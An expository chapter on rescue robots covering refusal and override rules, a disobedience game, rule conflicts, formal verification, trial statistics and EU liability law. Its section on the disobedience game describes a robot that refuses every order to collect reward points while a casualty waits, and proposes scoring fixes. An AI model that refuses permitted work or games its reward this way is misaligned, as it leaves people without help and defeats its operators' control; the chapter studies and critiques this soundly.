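A robot can also be wrong to refuse. It may mistake steam for smoke, or its map may still show a person who left ten minutes ago. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues argue that a robot should give reasons for every refusal and that people should be able to override some refusals but not others. The first two columns below follow their proposal, and the examples apply it to rescue.

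| Why the robot refuses | May the user override it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It can't do the task | No | Climbing a staircase that has collapsed |
| The order would endanger the user | Yes | Cutting a prop beside the operator |
| The order would endanger other people or the surroundings | No | Pushing over a wall with people behind it |
| The order would endanger the robot | In an emergency | Entering a fire that will probably destroy it |
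| The order is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | Sending a casualty's picture to a television station |
| The order is inefficient | In an emergency | Searching a room that another robot is about to search |

To override a refusal, the user must have the authority to do so and must accept liability for the result. If the robot refuses on ethical or legal grounds, the user must also discuss the matter with it. Slavkovik and colleagues base the difference between the second and third rows on consent. An operator can accept a risk to herself, but people working nearby can't accept or reject the risk she imposes on them.

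If the operator is the person at risk, an override is reasonable up to a point. She may know that the prop isn't carrying any weight. But if the ceiling falls on her, her colleagues will have to risk going in after her, so a fire service might require the incident commander's agreement. Slavkovik and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. They first write that a user should have no choice where obeying would lead to serious harm to the user or anyone else, but their table and later discussion allow the user to accept the danger.

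The ban on overriding a robot's refusal works best when it protects bystanders. The people behind the wall haven't agreed to the risk, and the operator may not even know they are there. A commander can still approve some risks to others if the rule allows it, as with the ban on crossing an occupied floor without approval. A robot that crosses with approval is following its rules, so there is no refusal to override.

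The proposal works badly for victims. Suppose a slab has pinned a man to the floor. Lifting it has a 20% chance of killing him, and if the robot leaves it, he has a 70% chance of bleeding to death. The commander orders the lift and the robot refuses because the man might die. He isn't the user, so he counts as one of the "other people" and nobody can override the refusal. The table covers the danger of obeying an order but not the danger of refusing it. When both risks fall on the same person, a medic or commander should be able to overrule the robot, with that person's consent if they can give it.

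The row on ethics has the opposite fault. Slavkovik and colleagues regard machines as tools that extend people's will, so they would let a person insist on an order that violates a norm if that person understands the violation and accepts liability. Under this rule, an operator could make the robot send a casualty's picture to a television station. But the casualty can't consent to this, just as a bystander can't consent to being hit by a falling wall. The casualty may be compensated later, but the picture won't become private again. When crews condemn an action outright, no one giving the robot orders at the scene should be able to override the prohibition.

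A robot that checked every order for reasons to refuse would also waste time. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest three ways to limit this: the robot could refuse a fixed set of orders, run its checks only when something triggers them, or learn from experience which orders to check more closely. The first two suit rescue work better because crews can find out in training what the robot will refuse, whereas they might first discover a newly learned objection during a rescue.

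### Rewarding a robot for refusing

Designers could also use rewards to train a robot to refuse. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) study this with a mathematical game between a leader, such as an operator, and a follower, such as a robot. In each round, the leader proposes an action and the follower obeys or refuses. If the follower refuses, nothing changes and the leader proposes again. The game ends when they reach the goal or the leader comes to harm.

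The two players know different things. The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal, but can't distinguish harmful actions from the rest. The follower can distinguish all three kinds. They score points as follows:

| What the robot does | Operator's points | Robot's points |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys an order that reaches the goal | +1 | 0 |
| Obeys a safe order that doesn't reach the goal | 0 | 0 |
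| Obeys a harmful order | −1 | −1 |
| Refuses a harmful order | 0 | +1 |
| Refuses any other order | 0 | −1 |

In a single round, the robot scores best by refusing harmful orders and obeying all others, as a designer would want, but over many rounds it may score higher by never finishing.

Suppose a search robot has slid into a basement. It can move around safely, but every way out crosses a floor that would collapse under it. The operator keeps ordering it to leave by one exit or another, and it earns a point each time it refuses. After 100 refusals it has 100 points, but completing the rescue would have earned it none. Hornig and Mirsky call this a safety trap, which they define as a set of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads only to another situation in the set.

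Hornig and Mirsky argue that skilled players will avoid these traps whenever the goal is reachable from the start. If the operator sees an order that reaches the goal, she can keep repeating it. The robot loses a point for each refusal and nothing for obeying, so it should obey. Hornig and Mirsky then reason backwards from this last step to the beginning, one step at a time, a method called backward induction.

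The argument is convincing for the last step, where the operator recognises the right order, but less so for the earlier steps. In those, Hornig and Mirsky have her choose among actions that eventually lead to the goal. It is unclear from the rules of the game how she would recognise these actions, since a safe step in the right direction looks the same to her as a harmful one.

In one small example, a robot stands in a hall with four doorways. One leads to a safe room from which the robot can reach a casualty, and the other three lead onto floors that will collapse. No doorway leads directly to the casualty, so the operator can't tell them apart and orders the robot through one at random each time. If the robot refuses to enter the dangerous doorways, it will refuse three orders on average before the operator picks the safe one. It therefore earns an average of three points before completing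 the rescue.

If the robot refuses every order, it gains a point three times out of four and loses one the fourth time, for an average gain of half a point per order. After six orders it has also earned three points on average. From then on it is ahead, and it can keep refusing indefinitely while the casualty waits. The operator may become suspicious once the robot has refused all four doorways, but she won't know which refusal was unjustified. If she had known the safe doorway from the start, she could have ordered the robot through it repeatedly until it had lost too many points to keep refusing. The guarantee therefore depends on the operator knowing the way, which she may not in a collapsed building.

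A designer can fix this by removing the bonus for refusing harmful orders and keeping the two penalties. The robot in the hall then loses a quarter of a point per order on average if it refuses everything, and loses nothing if it takes the safe doorway. Like the original scoring, the revised version needs no reward for reaching the goal, which Hornig and Mirsky consider an advantage because the robot can concentrate on safety.

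The robot in the basement has no safe way out, so better scoring won't free it. After refusing a few orders, it should recognise that it is making no progress and tell the operator, who can send a second robot or a crew with a rope. Hornig and Mirsky assume that the surroundings never change, but a basement can flood, so waiting there may also be dangerous. They also warn that a real system makes mistakes, so a robot in a safety trap might eventually obey a harmful order. If it has a 1% chance of obeying each harmful order, independently of the others, the chance that it has obeyed at least one reaches 50% by the 69th.

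### Does a robot have a duty to prevent harm?

When a robot's inaction lets somebody die, the robot has broken a rule only if it has a duty to prevent harm, not just a duty to avoid causing it.

Weld and Etzioni considered such a duty and decided against a general one. Their dont-disturb and restore instructions govern only the robot's own actions. If extended to other people, the instructions would require the robot to try to stop anyone from breaking a dont-disturb rule and to clean up after everybody. Weld and Etzioni call an agent "vigilant" if it prevents people from harming themselves, and note that a computer does this in a small way when it prompts you to confirm that you want to delete all your files.

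One of Weld and Etzioni's objections is that the robot doesn't know what other people are trying to achieve. A firefighter might break a window to let smoke out, and a vigilant robot might board it up again. The robot would also have trouble telling whether somebody had finished a job or only paused. They expected users to find such interference extremely annoying. Their third objection, that the robot might neglect useful work to look for dangers, also applies to a rescue robot, because a disaster site has almost endless dangers.

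A rescue robot exists to prevent harm, so it needs some duty to do so, but a designer could limit that duty to the robot's task. The robot would have to help the casualties it was sent to, as far as its other rules allowed, and report any other danger it found without acting on it. Reporting usually takes little effort and leaves the decision with somebody who knows what the rest of the team is doing.

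### When every option breaks a rule

Even a limited duty can conflict with a prohibition. Suppose water is rising in a cellar where a beam has pinned a woman to the floor, and the robot sent to help her has lost its radio link. If it does nothing, she has a 95% chance of drowning. If it lifts the beam, her chance of dying falls to 20%, but the ceiling has a 10% chance of collapsing and killing a man in the next room, who would otherwise be safe. The robot is required to help the casualty it was sent to, but a second rule forbids it to endanger anyone who is safe.

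The robot should first look for an action that breaks neither rule, such as propping up the ceiling before it lifts the beam. If there is none, it has to settle the conflict by a method its designer chose in advance.

**Strict ranking** puts the rules in a fixed order, as Weld and Etzioni did, and the robot always follows the higher rule when two conflict. If not endangering the man ranks first, the robot waits. The best argument for strict ranking is that everyone can know in advance what the robot will do, and nobody can change its decision by jamming the radio or exaggerating the emergency. But the ranking doesn't depend on how large the risks are. The robot would let the woman drown even if the risk to the man were one in a million, unless the rule excluded risks below a certain size.

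**Least violation** compares how badly each option would break the rules and chooses the least bad. The simplest measure is the expected number of deaths, which is 0.95 if the robot waits and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 if it lifts the beam, so it lifts. This method can give an answer even when every option is forbidden, and the answer changes with the size of the risks. Its main weakness is that somebody has to choose the weights, and no measurement can determine which weights are right. Many people think it is worse to kill a man who was safe than to fail to save a woman who was already in danger. If the designer counts his death as ten times as bad as hers, lifting the beam scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, and the robot waits. The decision switches from lifting to waiting when his death counts for more than 7.5 times as much as hers.

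**Exceptions agreed beforehand** state when a rule doesn't apply. For example, a robot might be allowed to endanger someone who is safe if a casualty will otherwise die before help arrives and the risk to the other person is below 5%. If the risk were 10%, the robot in the cellar would wait. A similar exception could let Mirsky's warehouse robot leave its site to move explosives away from a fire. People can discuss such exceptions calmly with the fire service and the public, and test them in exercises. But people can't foresee every conflict, and the robot may misjudge whether the conditions are met. Someone could also mislead the robot about the conditions, as a person could have misled Briggs and Scheutz's robot by falsely promising to catch it.

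**Handing the choice to a person** works best when that person knows something the robot doesn't, such as that the man next door has just climbed out. A commander also has the authority to make such decisions and can explain them afterwards. But nobody may be able to answer before the woman drowns. Even with a working link, the person may decide badly. Paul found it hard to explain to his command post over the radio how his dog worked, and the people there rejected information that turned out to be correct. A robot should therefore ask early, while it still has a link, and send evidence that someone unfamiliar with the robot can judge.

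The methods work better together. Exceptions can cover the conflicts that people foresee, and a person can decide the others when there is time. If nobody answers, the robot should follow the ranking. Least violation can help the robot decide what to recommend. It can also settle cases where every option breaks the highest-ranked rule, such as when two people are in danger and the robot can reach only one.

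With these exceptions and this ranking, the robot would leave the woman to drown, although lifting the beam would probably have saved her and harmed nobody. That is a serious drawback of making the robot predictable. A fire service that finds it unacceptable should raise the 5% limit before the next disaster, rather than leave the robot to decide during a rescue how much one person's life counts against another's.

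### Keeping people's options open

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose a way for robots to protect people without written rules about harm. They use a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's possible actions could affect what it will later perceive. For a single step, they define it as

E(r) = max I(Sₜ₊₁; Aₜ | r)

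where r is the state of the world, Aₜ is the agent's action and Sₜ₊₁ is what it senses next. I is the amount of information, in bits, that the action carries about the later sensation, and the maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If nothing happens by chance, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. A trapped woman who can't change anything around her has an empowerment of 0 bits. If she could reach any of eight places, she would have 3 bits.

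Salge and Polani suggest that a robot should try to preserve three kinds of empowerment, each corresponding roughly to one of Asimov's laws. Preserving the human's empowerment protects the person, because injuries and obstacles reduce what a person can do. Preserving the influence of the human's actions on what the robot senses keeps the robot within reach and responsive. Preserving the robot's own empowerment keeps it from getting stuck or damaged.

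In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but can't hurt the robot. Without needing a specific rule about lasers, the robot scores highest when it stands in the beam so that the person can get past. It has a reason to do this only when the person is close enough to use the gap.

The method could also handle situations where a fixed rule works badly. Scientific American's *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans*, an essay from the same research, gives the example of a robot that generally avoids pushing people but would push someone out of the way of a falling object. The robot also wouldn't lock people up for their own protection, because that would reduce their empowerment.

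The empowerment approach has several weaknesses in rescue work. An unconscious casualty can't do anything in the next few minutes, so a robot that looks only that far ahead would find no empowerment to protect. It might also count it as harm when medics strap a man to a stretcher, since this takes away nearly all his options until he reaches hospital. Looking further ahead could avoid both errors, but Salge and Polani acknowledge that longer periods require better methods. They also note that the robot has to recognise people and estimate roughly what they can perceive and do, which is difficult when those people are under rubble.

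A robot's efforts to preserve its own empowerment may also interfere with a search. Salge and Polani describe a real robot that followed a person while trying to preserve its freedom of movement. It avoided a narrow passage because it would have had fewer options inside, but a search robot has to enter such passages. In a computer game, researchers got a companion character to follow the player through a corridor by also giving weight to its influence on the player. But someone must again decide how much each kind of empowerment counts, and in the cellar someone would also have to choose between the woman's options and the man's.

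Salge and Polani treat empowerment as secondary to the robot's main task and don't claim that it is a complete account of ethical behaviour. Empowerment is more promising for choosing among actions that the rules already permit. For example, a robot that has to wait could stop beside a doorway instead of in it, so that medics and casualties can get through.

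## How can prohibitions be tested beforehand, and who answers for a breach?

Before a fire service sends a robot into an occupied building, it needs evidence that the robot will obey its prohibitions. Engineers can prove properties of the software, or they can test the whole robot many times and count its failures. Neither method gives a fire chief quite enough assurance. If the robot hurts somebody, it may also be unclear who has to answer for it.

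### Proving what the robot will decide

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property in every situation it could meet. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) applied it to a search robot in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. They used model checking, in which software searches all the possible runs of a program for one that breaks the property.

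Their robot looks for a person buried after an earthquake. The site is a grid of nine squares, and the robot can detect the person only from the same square. A separate control system drives the motors, so the decision program deals only with beliefs, goals and plans. Its goal is to leave, but it may leave only once it believes that it has found the person or that the whole area is empty. Written as a property to check, this becomes: at all times, if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. In symbols:

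□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

Here □ means "at all times", B means "the robot believes", ⇒ means "implies" and ∨ means "or".

Each time the program read a sensor, the checker explored both possible results, a person or nobody. The property held in every run. Another check showed that a robot that never sees anybody will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares, so it won't give up halfway.

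The property does allow the robot to leave once it believes it has found the person. In this scenario it is supposed to call a second robot, which lifts rubble, and further properties cover that step. One is that the searcher will message the lifter if it finds somebody. Another is that if the lifter believes a person is in a certain square, it will eventually either intend to free them or believe they are free. Dennis and colleagues verified this last property, but they couldn't prove that the lifter would free anybody, because the rubble might never clear. A designer could use the same method to check a prohibition such as "never leave a person you have detected until you have reported them".

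All these proofs concern what the robot believes, so it can satisfy the property and still leave a person behind. If dust has blinded its sensor, for example, the robot can visit nine squares, believe each one is empty, and leave while the person is still there.

Dennis and colleagues accept this limit deliberately. Nobody can model a disaster site completely, and trying to do so for a proof would bury assumptions about the site deep in the model, where users might never notice them. They prefer to prove that the robot never knowingly makes a bad choice, and to state any assumptions about the world separately. To prove that the robot will find the person, they had to add three assumptions: the sensors detect the person exactly when the robot and the person are in the same square, the robot is always in the square it believes it is in, and the person stays still. Without the last assumption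 the proof fails, because the robot and the person could keep missing each other.

A fire service can use that list to decide what to test. If the sensor detects only nine in ten buried people, the proof about the decision program remains valid, but the robot will miss people.

The method needs a decision program with explicit rules and a manageable number of situations. A large language model has no explicit rules to check, but a runtime monitor often has them. An engineer could therefore prove that the monitor never approves a plan to enter a room its data marks as off limits, whatever the planner proposes. The method also works beyond simple grid examples. Dennis and colleagues applied it to decision software for teams of satellites, which engineers had originally written without verification in mind.

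### What a run of successes can prove

Trials test the sensors, motors and software together. In MIT trials of SANDO, a planner for drones flying among moving obstacles, Kondo and colleagues reported 12 flights without a collision. New Atlas cautions that 12 successes don't prove the drone is ready for every disaster.

If a drone has the same chance p of crashing on every flight, and the flights are independent, its chance of completing n flights without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

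p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A drone that crashed on 22% of its flights would still complete 12 in a row about one time in 20, so 12 crash-free flights rule out only failure rates above about 22%, at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, since a perfect drone would have produced the same result.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
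| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For 30 trials or more, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. To show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 searches, a team needs about 3,000 searches without a failure, which takes 500 days at six searches a day. If the robot fails once, the team needs about 4,740 searches in total.

Even one failure in 1,000 searches may be too many, since it means an 18% chance of at least one failure over 200 searches. To bring that chance down to 1%, the robot would have to fail less than about once in 20,000 searches, and showing this would take about 60,000 trials without a failure, which is more than any fire service could run.

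A trial tests a prohibition only if the robot had an opportunity to break it. Suppose a robot completes 3,000 searches without crossing a floor that has somebody beneath it, but only 60 of the searches included such a floor. The team then has 60 relevant trials, and the robot might still break the rule in up to 4.9% of the cases where it matters. The team can make every run a relevant trial by putting a mannequin beneath a floor that offers the robot a shortcut.

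### Why disaster sites weaken the figures

The calculation assumes that trials are independent and resemble the real job. Suppose a team runs its robot 300 times in each of ten training buildings, 3,000 runs in all, without a failure. These runs may not be independent, because many causes of failure belong to the building, such as a shiny floor that disrupts the range sensor. In the extreme case, where a robot either always fails in a particular building or never does, the 3,000 runs amount to only ten independent trials, and the robot could still fail in up to 26% of buildings. One run in each of 300 buildings would be more informative than 300 runs in each of ten.

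Testing in more buildings helps only if they resemble the ones that collapse. A training site is usually safe enough for people to work in, so it leaves out many of the hazards of a real site, and no formula can correct for a hazard that never appeared in the trials.

New software raises a similar problem. If the manufacturer replaces the planner after 3,000 trials, the results apply to the old version of the robot. The team may be able to keep some of the evidence if the monitor hasn't changed, but the new planner may propose moves that the monitor has never checked.

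Simulation can run thousands of tests overnight, but the results depend on what information the simulator gives the robot. SANDO, for instance, did much worse in simulation when it had to detect moving obstacles itself.

A sensible team would therefore use proofs to check the decision program and use most of its trials to test the assumptions behind those proofs. It could test a person detector on 3,000 scenes of half-buried mannequins much faster than it could run 3,000 full searches. It would still need some full searches, because a detector that works on a tripod may fail on a robot that shakes as it climbs.

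### Standard courses for response robots

Buyers can use standard tests to compare some of the abilities of different robots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed test methods for response robots, and ASTM International has published many of them as standards. Most of the tests measure one ability at a time. A robot may have to cross gaps, hurdles, ramps, stairs or a field of wooden blocks set at different heights. Other tests measure how far its radio reaches, how long its battery lasts, how much detail the operator can see through its camera and how well its arm handles objects. The operator usually works out of sight of the robot, as at a real incident.

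Laboratories can build much of the test equipment from cheap materials, so a fire service can compare robots tested in different places. Robots must also repeat the tests, since a single successful climb proves little. If a robot climbs the stairs 30 times without failing, testers can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least about 90%.

But these courses measure what a robot can do, not whether it refrains from prohibited actions. A robot could get top marks on the stairs and still climb a staircase with an injured man beneath it. The wooden blocks don't burn, shift under the robot or hide a leaking gas pipe. And because a person usually steers, a good score may reflect the operator's skill as much as the robot's abilities.

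A test laboratory could add prohibitions to the existing courses. It could place the shortest route through a forbidden zone, cut the radio just before the robot needs approval, or give the robot an out-of-date map. The score would be the number of breaches, reported with the number of opportunities to commit one. DARPA's triage contest did part of this by setting minimum distances from casualties and a boundary the robots were not allowed to cross.

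### Putting the first duty on people

A robot can pass every available test and still be the wrong machine for a particular site, and somebody has to make that judgement. In 2009 Robin Murphy and David Woods, the researcher who named the law of autonomy after her, proposed three laws to replace Asimov's:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless it and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
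2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it hands over control smoothly and keeps to the other two laws.

Asimov's first law makes the robot responsible for safety. Murphy and Woods object that a robot is legally a product and can't be held responsible, so people will look for whoever set it up badly or failed to stop it. They want designers to prepare for trouble even when its exact form can't be predicted. A radio link, for example, is almost certain to fail somewhere unpredictable, so a robot without a planned response is badly designed. They also recommend a formal safety plan, emergency checklists and a recorder like an aircraft's black box.

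The second law lets a robot ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the order. The third requires a robot to have reflexes of its own, because a remote operator sees events late and through a narrow view. But a robot that saves itself can still cause an accident if it hands back control badly. Suppose it grips the edge of a shaft to stop itself falling, then returns control to an operator who thinks it is on a level floor. She may drive it into the shaft. In a smooth transfer, the robot would hold still, show her the edge and wait for her to take over.

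The first law is hard to apply where professional standards don't yet exist, as is the case for testing prohibitions. It also makes no exception for emergencies. If a child is trapped and the only robot within reach has never passed a test, a fire chief might reasonably send it anyway. She would still be responsible for that choice, and this responsibility is the strongest part of the proposal.

### What European law will require

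*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers most ground robots that a fire service might buy. It excludes machines specially designed for the military or police, and machines used in nuclear plants if compliance could undermine the plant's safety. It also excludes means of air transport, so drones mostly come under aviation law. An organisation that builds a robot and puts it into service for its own use counts as the manufacturer and takes on the manufacturer's duties.

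Manufacturers must assess the risks of the intended use and of misuse they could reasonably foresee. Stricter rules apply to machines whose behaviour can evolve and that work at varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". This is close to a hard legal constraint, but how much it rules out depends on how the manufacturer defines the task. An inspector can check a robot against "search the rooms marked on the map without moving debris", but "search the building" permits almost anything.

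The European Union also restricts potentially hazardous changes to a machine's settings or rules, whether operators or the machine itself make them. To relax a risk limit during a rescue, a commander might therefore need a mode that the manufacturer had designed and assessed beforehand. The regulation provides for lockable mode selectors and limiting some functions to certain operators, which would suit a robot with separate rules for fires, collapses and training.

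Its rules on supervision fit rescue work less well. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, or if a validation signal doesn't arrive within a set time. An autonomous mobile machine must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that lets a person receive alerts and stop it, start it or move it to safety from a distance. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active. Read strictly, this rule would immobilise a search robot that lost its link in a basement, even though the ability to keep working without a link is one of the best reasons to make it autonomous.

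Manufacturers have some room to argue. The supervision need not be continuous, and when the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, they must come as close to it as they can. The European Union also requires that a lost connection not create a hazard, which supports letting a robot retreat from a burning floor after losing contact. But manufacturers cannot safely assume that the authorities will accept this argument for a robot that keeps searching.

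The high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act of 2024 include classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or setting their priorities, and triaging patients in an emergency. A robot that ranks casualties for evacuation would probably fall under the act, although systems used exclusively for military purposes are exempt. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it and disregard or reverse its output. DARPA's contest barred such corrections, but a European ambulance service would need a system that lets medics make them.

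These duties don't apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending law, the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in a package that came into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include triage and dispatch, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

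EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that, under the same package, machine manufacturers will meet the main technical requirements for high-risk AI through the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act, which should spare them a second assessment. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add those requirements to the regulation. In the meantime, the regulation's own safety requirements apply in full from January 2027, although it has no harmonised standards for AI yet.

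The package also narrows what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), AI has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only assists users, improves efficiency or automates a task. A monitor that stops a robot from hitting people would qualify, but a planner that chooses the fastest search route might not. This distinction is reasonable if the monitor works independently, but less so if both programs rely on the same faulty map.

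### A different answer in orbit

International law is clearer about who must pay for damage caused by satellite servicing. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments are responsible for their countries' activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. The Liability Convention of 1972 makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, regardless of fault. The launching state can be the country that launched the spacecraft, the one that arranged the launch, or the one whose territory or facility was used.

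If a falling servicing robot hits a farmer's barn, the farmer doesn't have to work out whether the software, the operator or the manufacturer caused the crash, because his government can claim compensation from the launching state. By contrast, the Machinery Regulation governs how manufacturers build and sell robots but doesn't settle who compensates a person injured by one.

Liability is less clear when one spacecraft damages another in orbit, where the launching state pays only if it or people for whom it is responsible were at fault. The convention doesn't define fault. Suppose a servicing robot backs away from a satellite along an approved path, as its rules require, and hits a third spacecraft that its sensors missed. The owner of the damaged craft might blame the sensors, the approved path or the decision to let the robot retreat without an operator's confirmation. The launching state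 could reply that everybody followed good practice.

### When the robot stays within its discretion

Responsibility is easiest to assign when someone has clearly broken the rules. A manufacturer whose monitor lets through a forbidden action has probably sold a defective machine. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that an operator who overrides a robot's refusal accept liability for the result. Responsibility is harder to assign when the robot does only what people have allowed it to do.

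Suppose a fire service lets its robot choose its own route as long as the risk of bringing down a floor or staircase stays below 1% at each crossing. The robot climbs a staircase where it estimates the risk at 0.5%. The staircase collapses and kills a man nobody knew was there. The monitor worked, the operator was watching another robot as planned, and the robot broke no rule.

The man's family might sue the manufacturer. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software as well as hardware, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The family wouldn't have to prove negligence, but they would generally have to show that the robot was defective. One collapse can't show that the 0.5% estimate was wrong, because even if it was correct, about one crossing in 200 would end in a collapse. The family would need records of many similar crossings, just as the manufacturer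 needs many trials to show that the robot is safe. Courts may presume a defect if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and a defect seems likely, but how they would apply this to a risk estimate is unclear.

They could also blame the fire service, which chose the robot and accepted the 1% limit. Whether that was negligent depends on national law and on what other fire services would have done, and few of them have experience with such limits. The operator has the strongest defence, since the service had decided that the robot could act without her approval, but she may still get the blame. Murphy and Woods point out that organisations often blame human error for an accident even when the machine was running by itself.

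A fire service can reduce this uncertainty by recording who granted each kind of discretion, for which sites and up to what risk. The family could then challenge the 1% limit itself, without proving that the robot misjudged the staircase. The people who set the limit would also have a reason to choose it carefully.

For software-based safety systems in machines with evolving behaviour, the European Union requires data on safety-related decisions to be available for one year, but only so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks. The rule gives a victim's family no right to see the data, and a court case may begin after the year is over. A fire service that wants to know why its robot chose a particular staircase should make sure the purchase contract lets it keep its own copy of the data.
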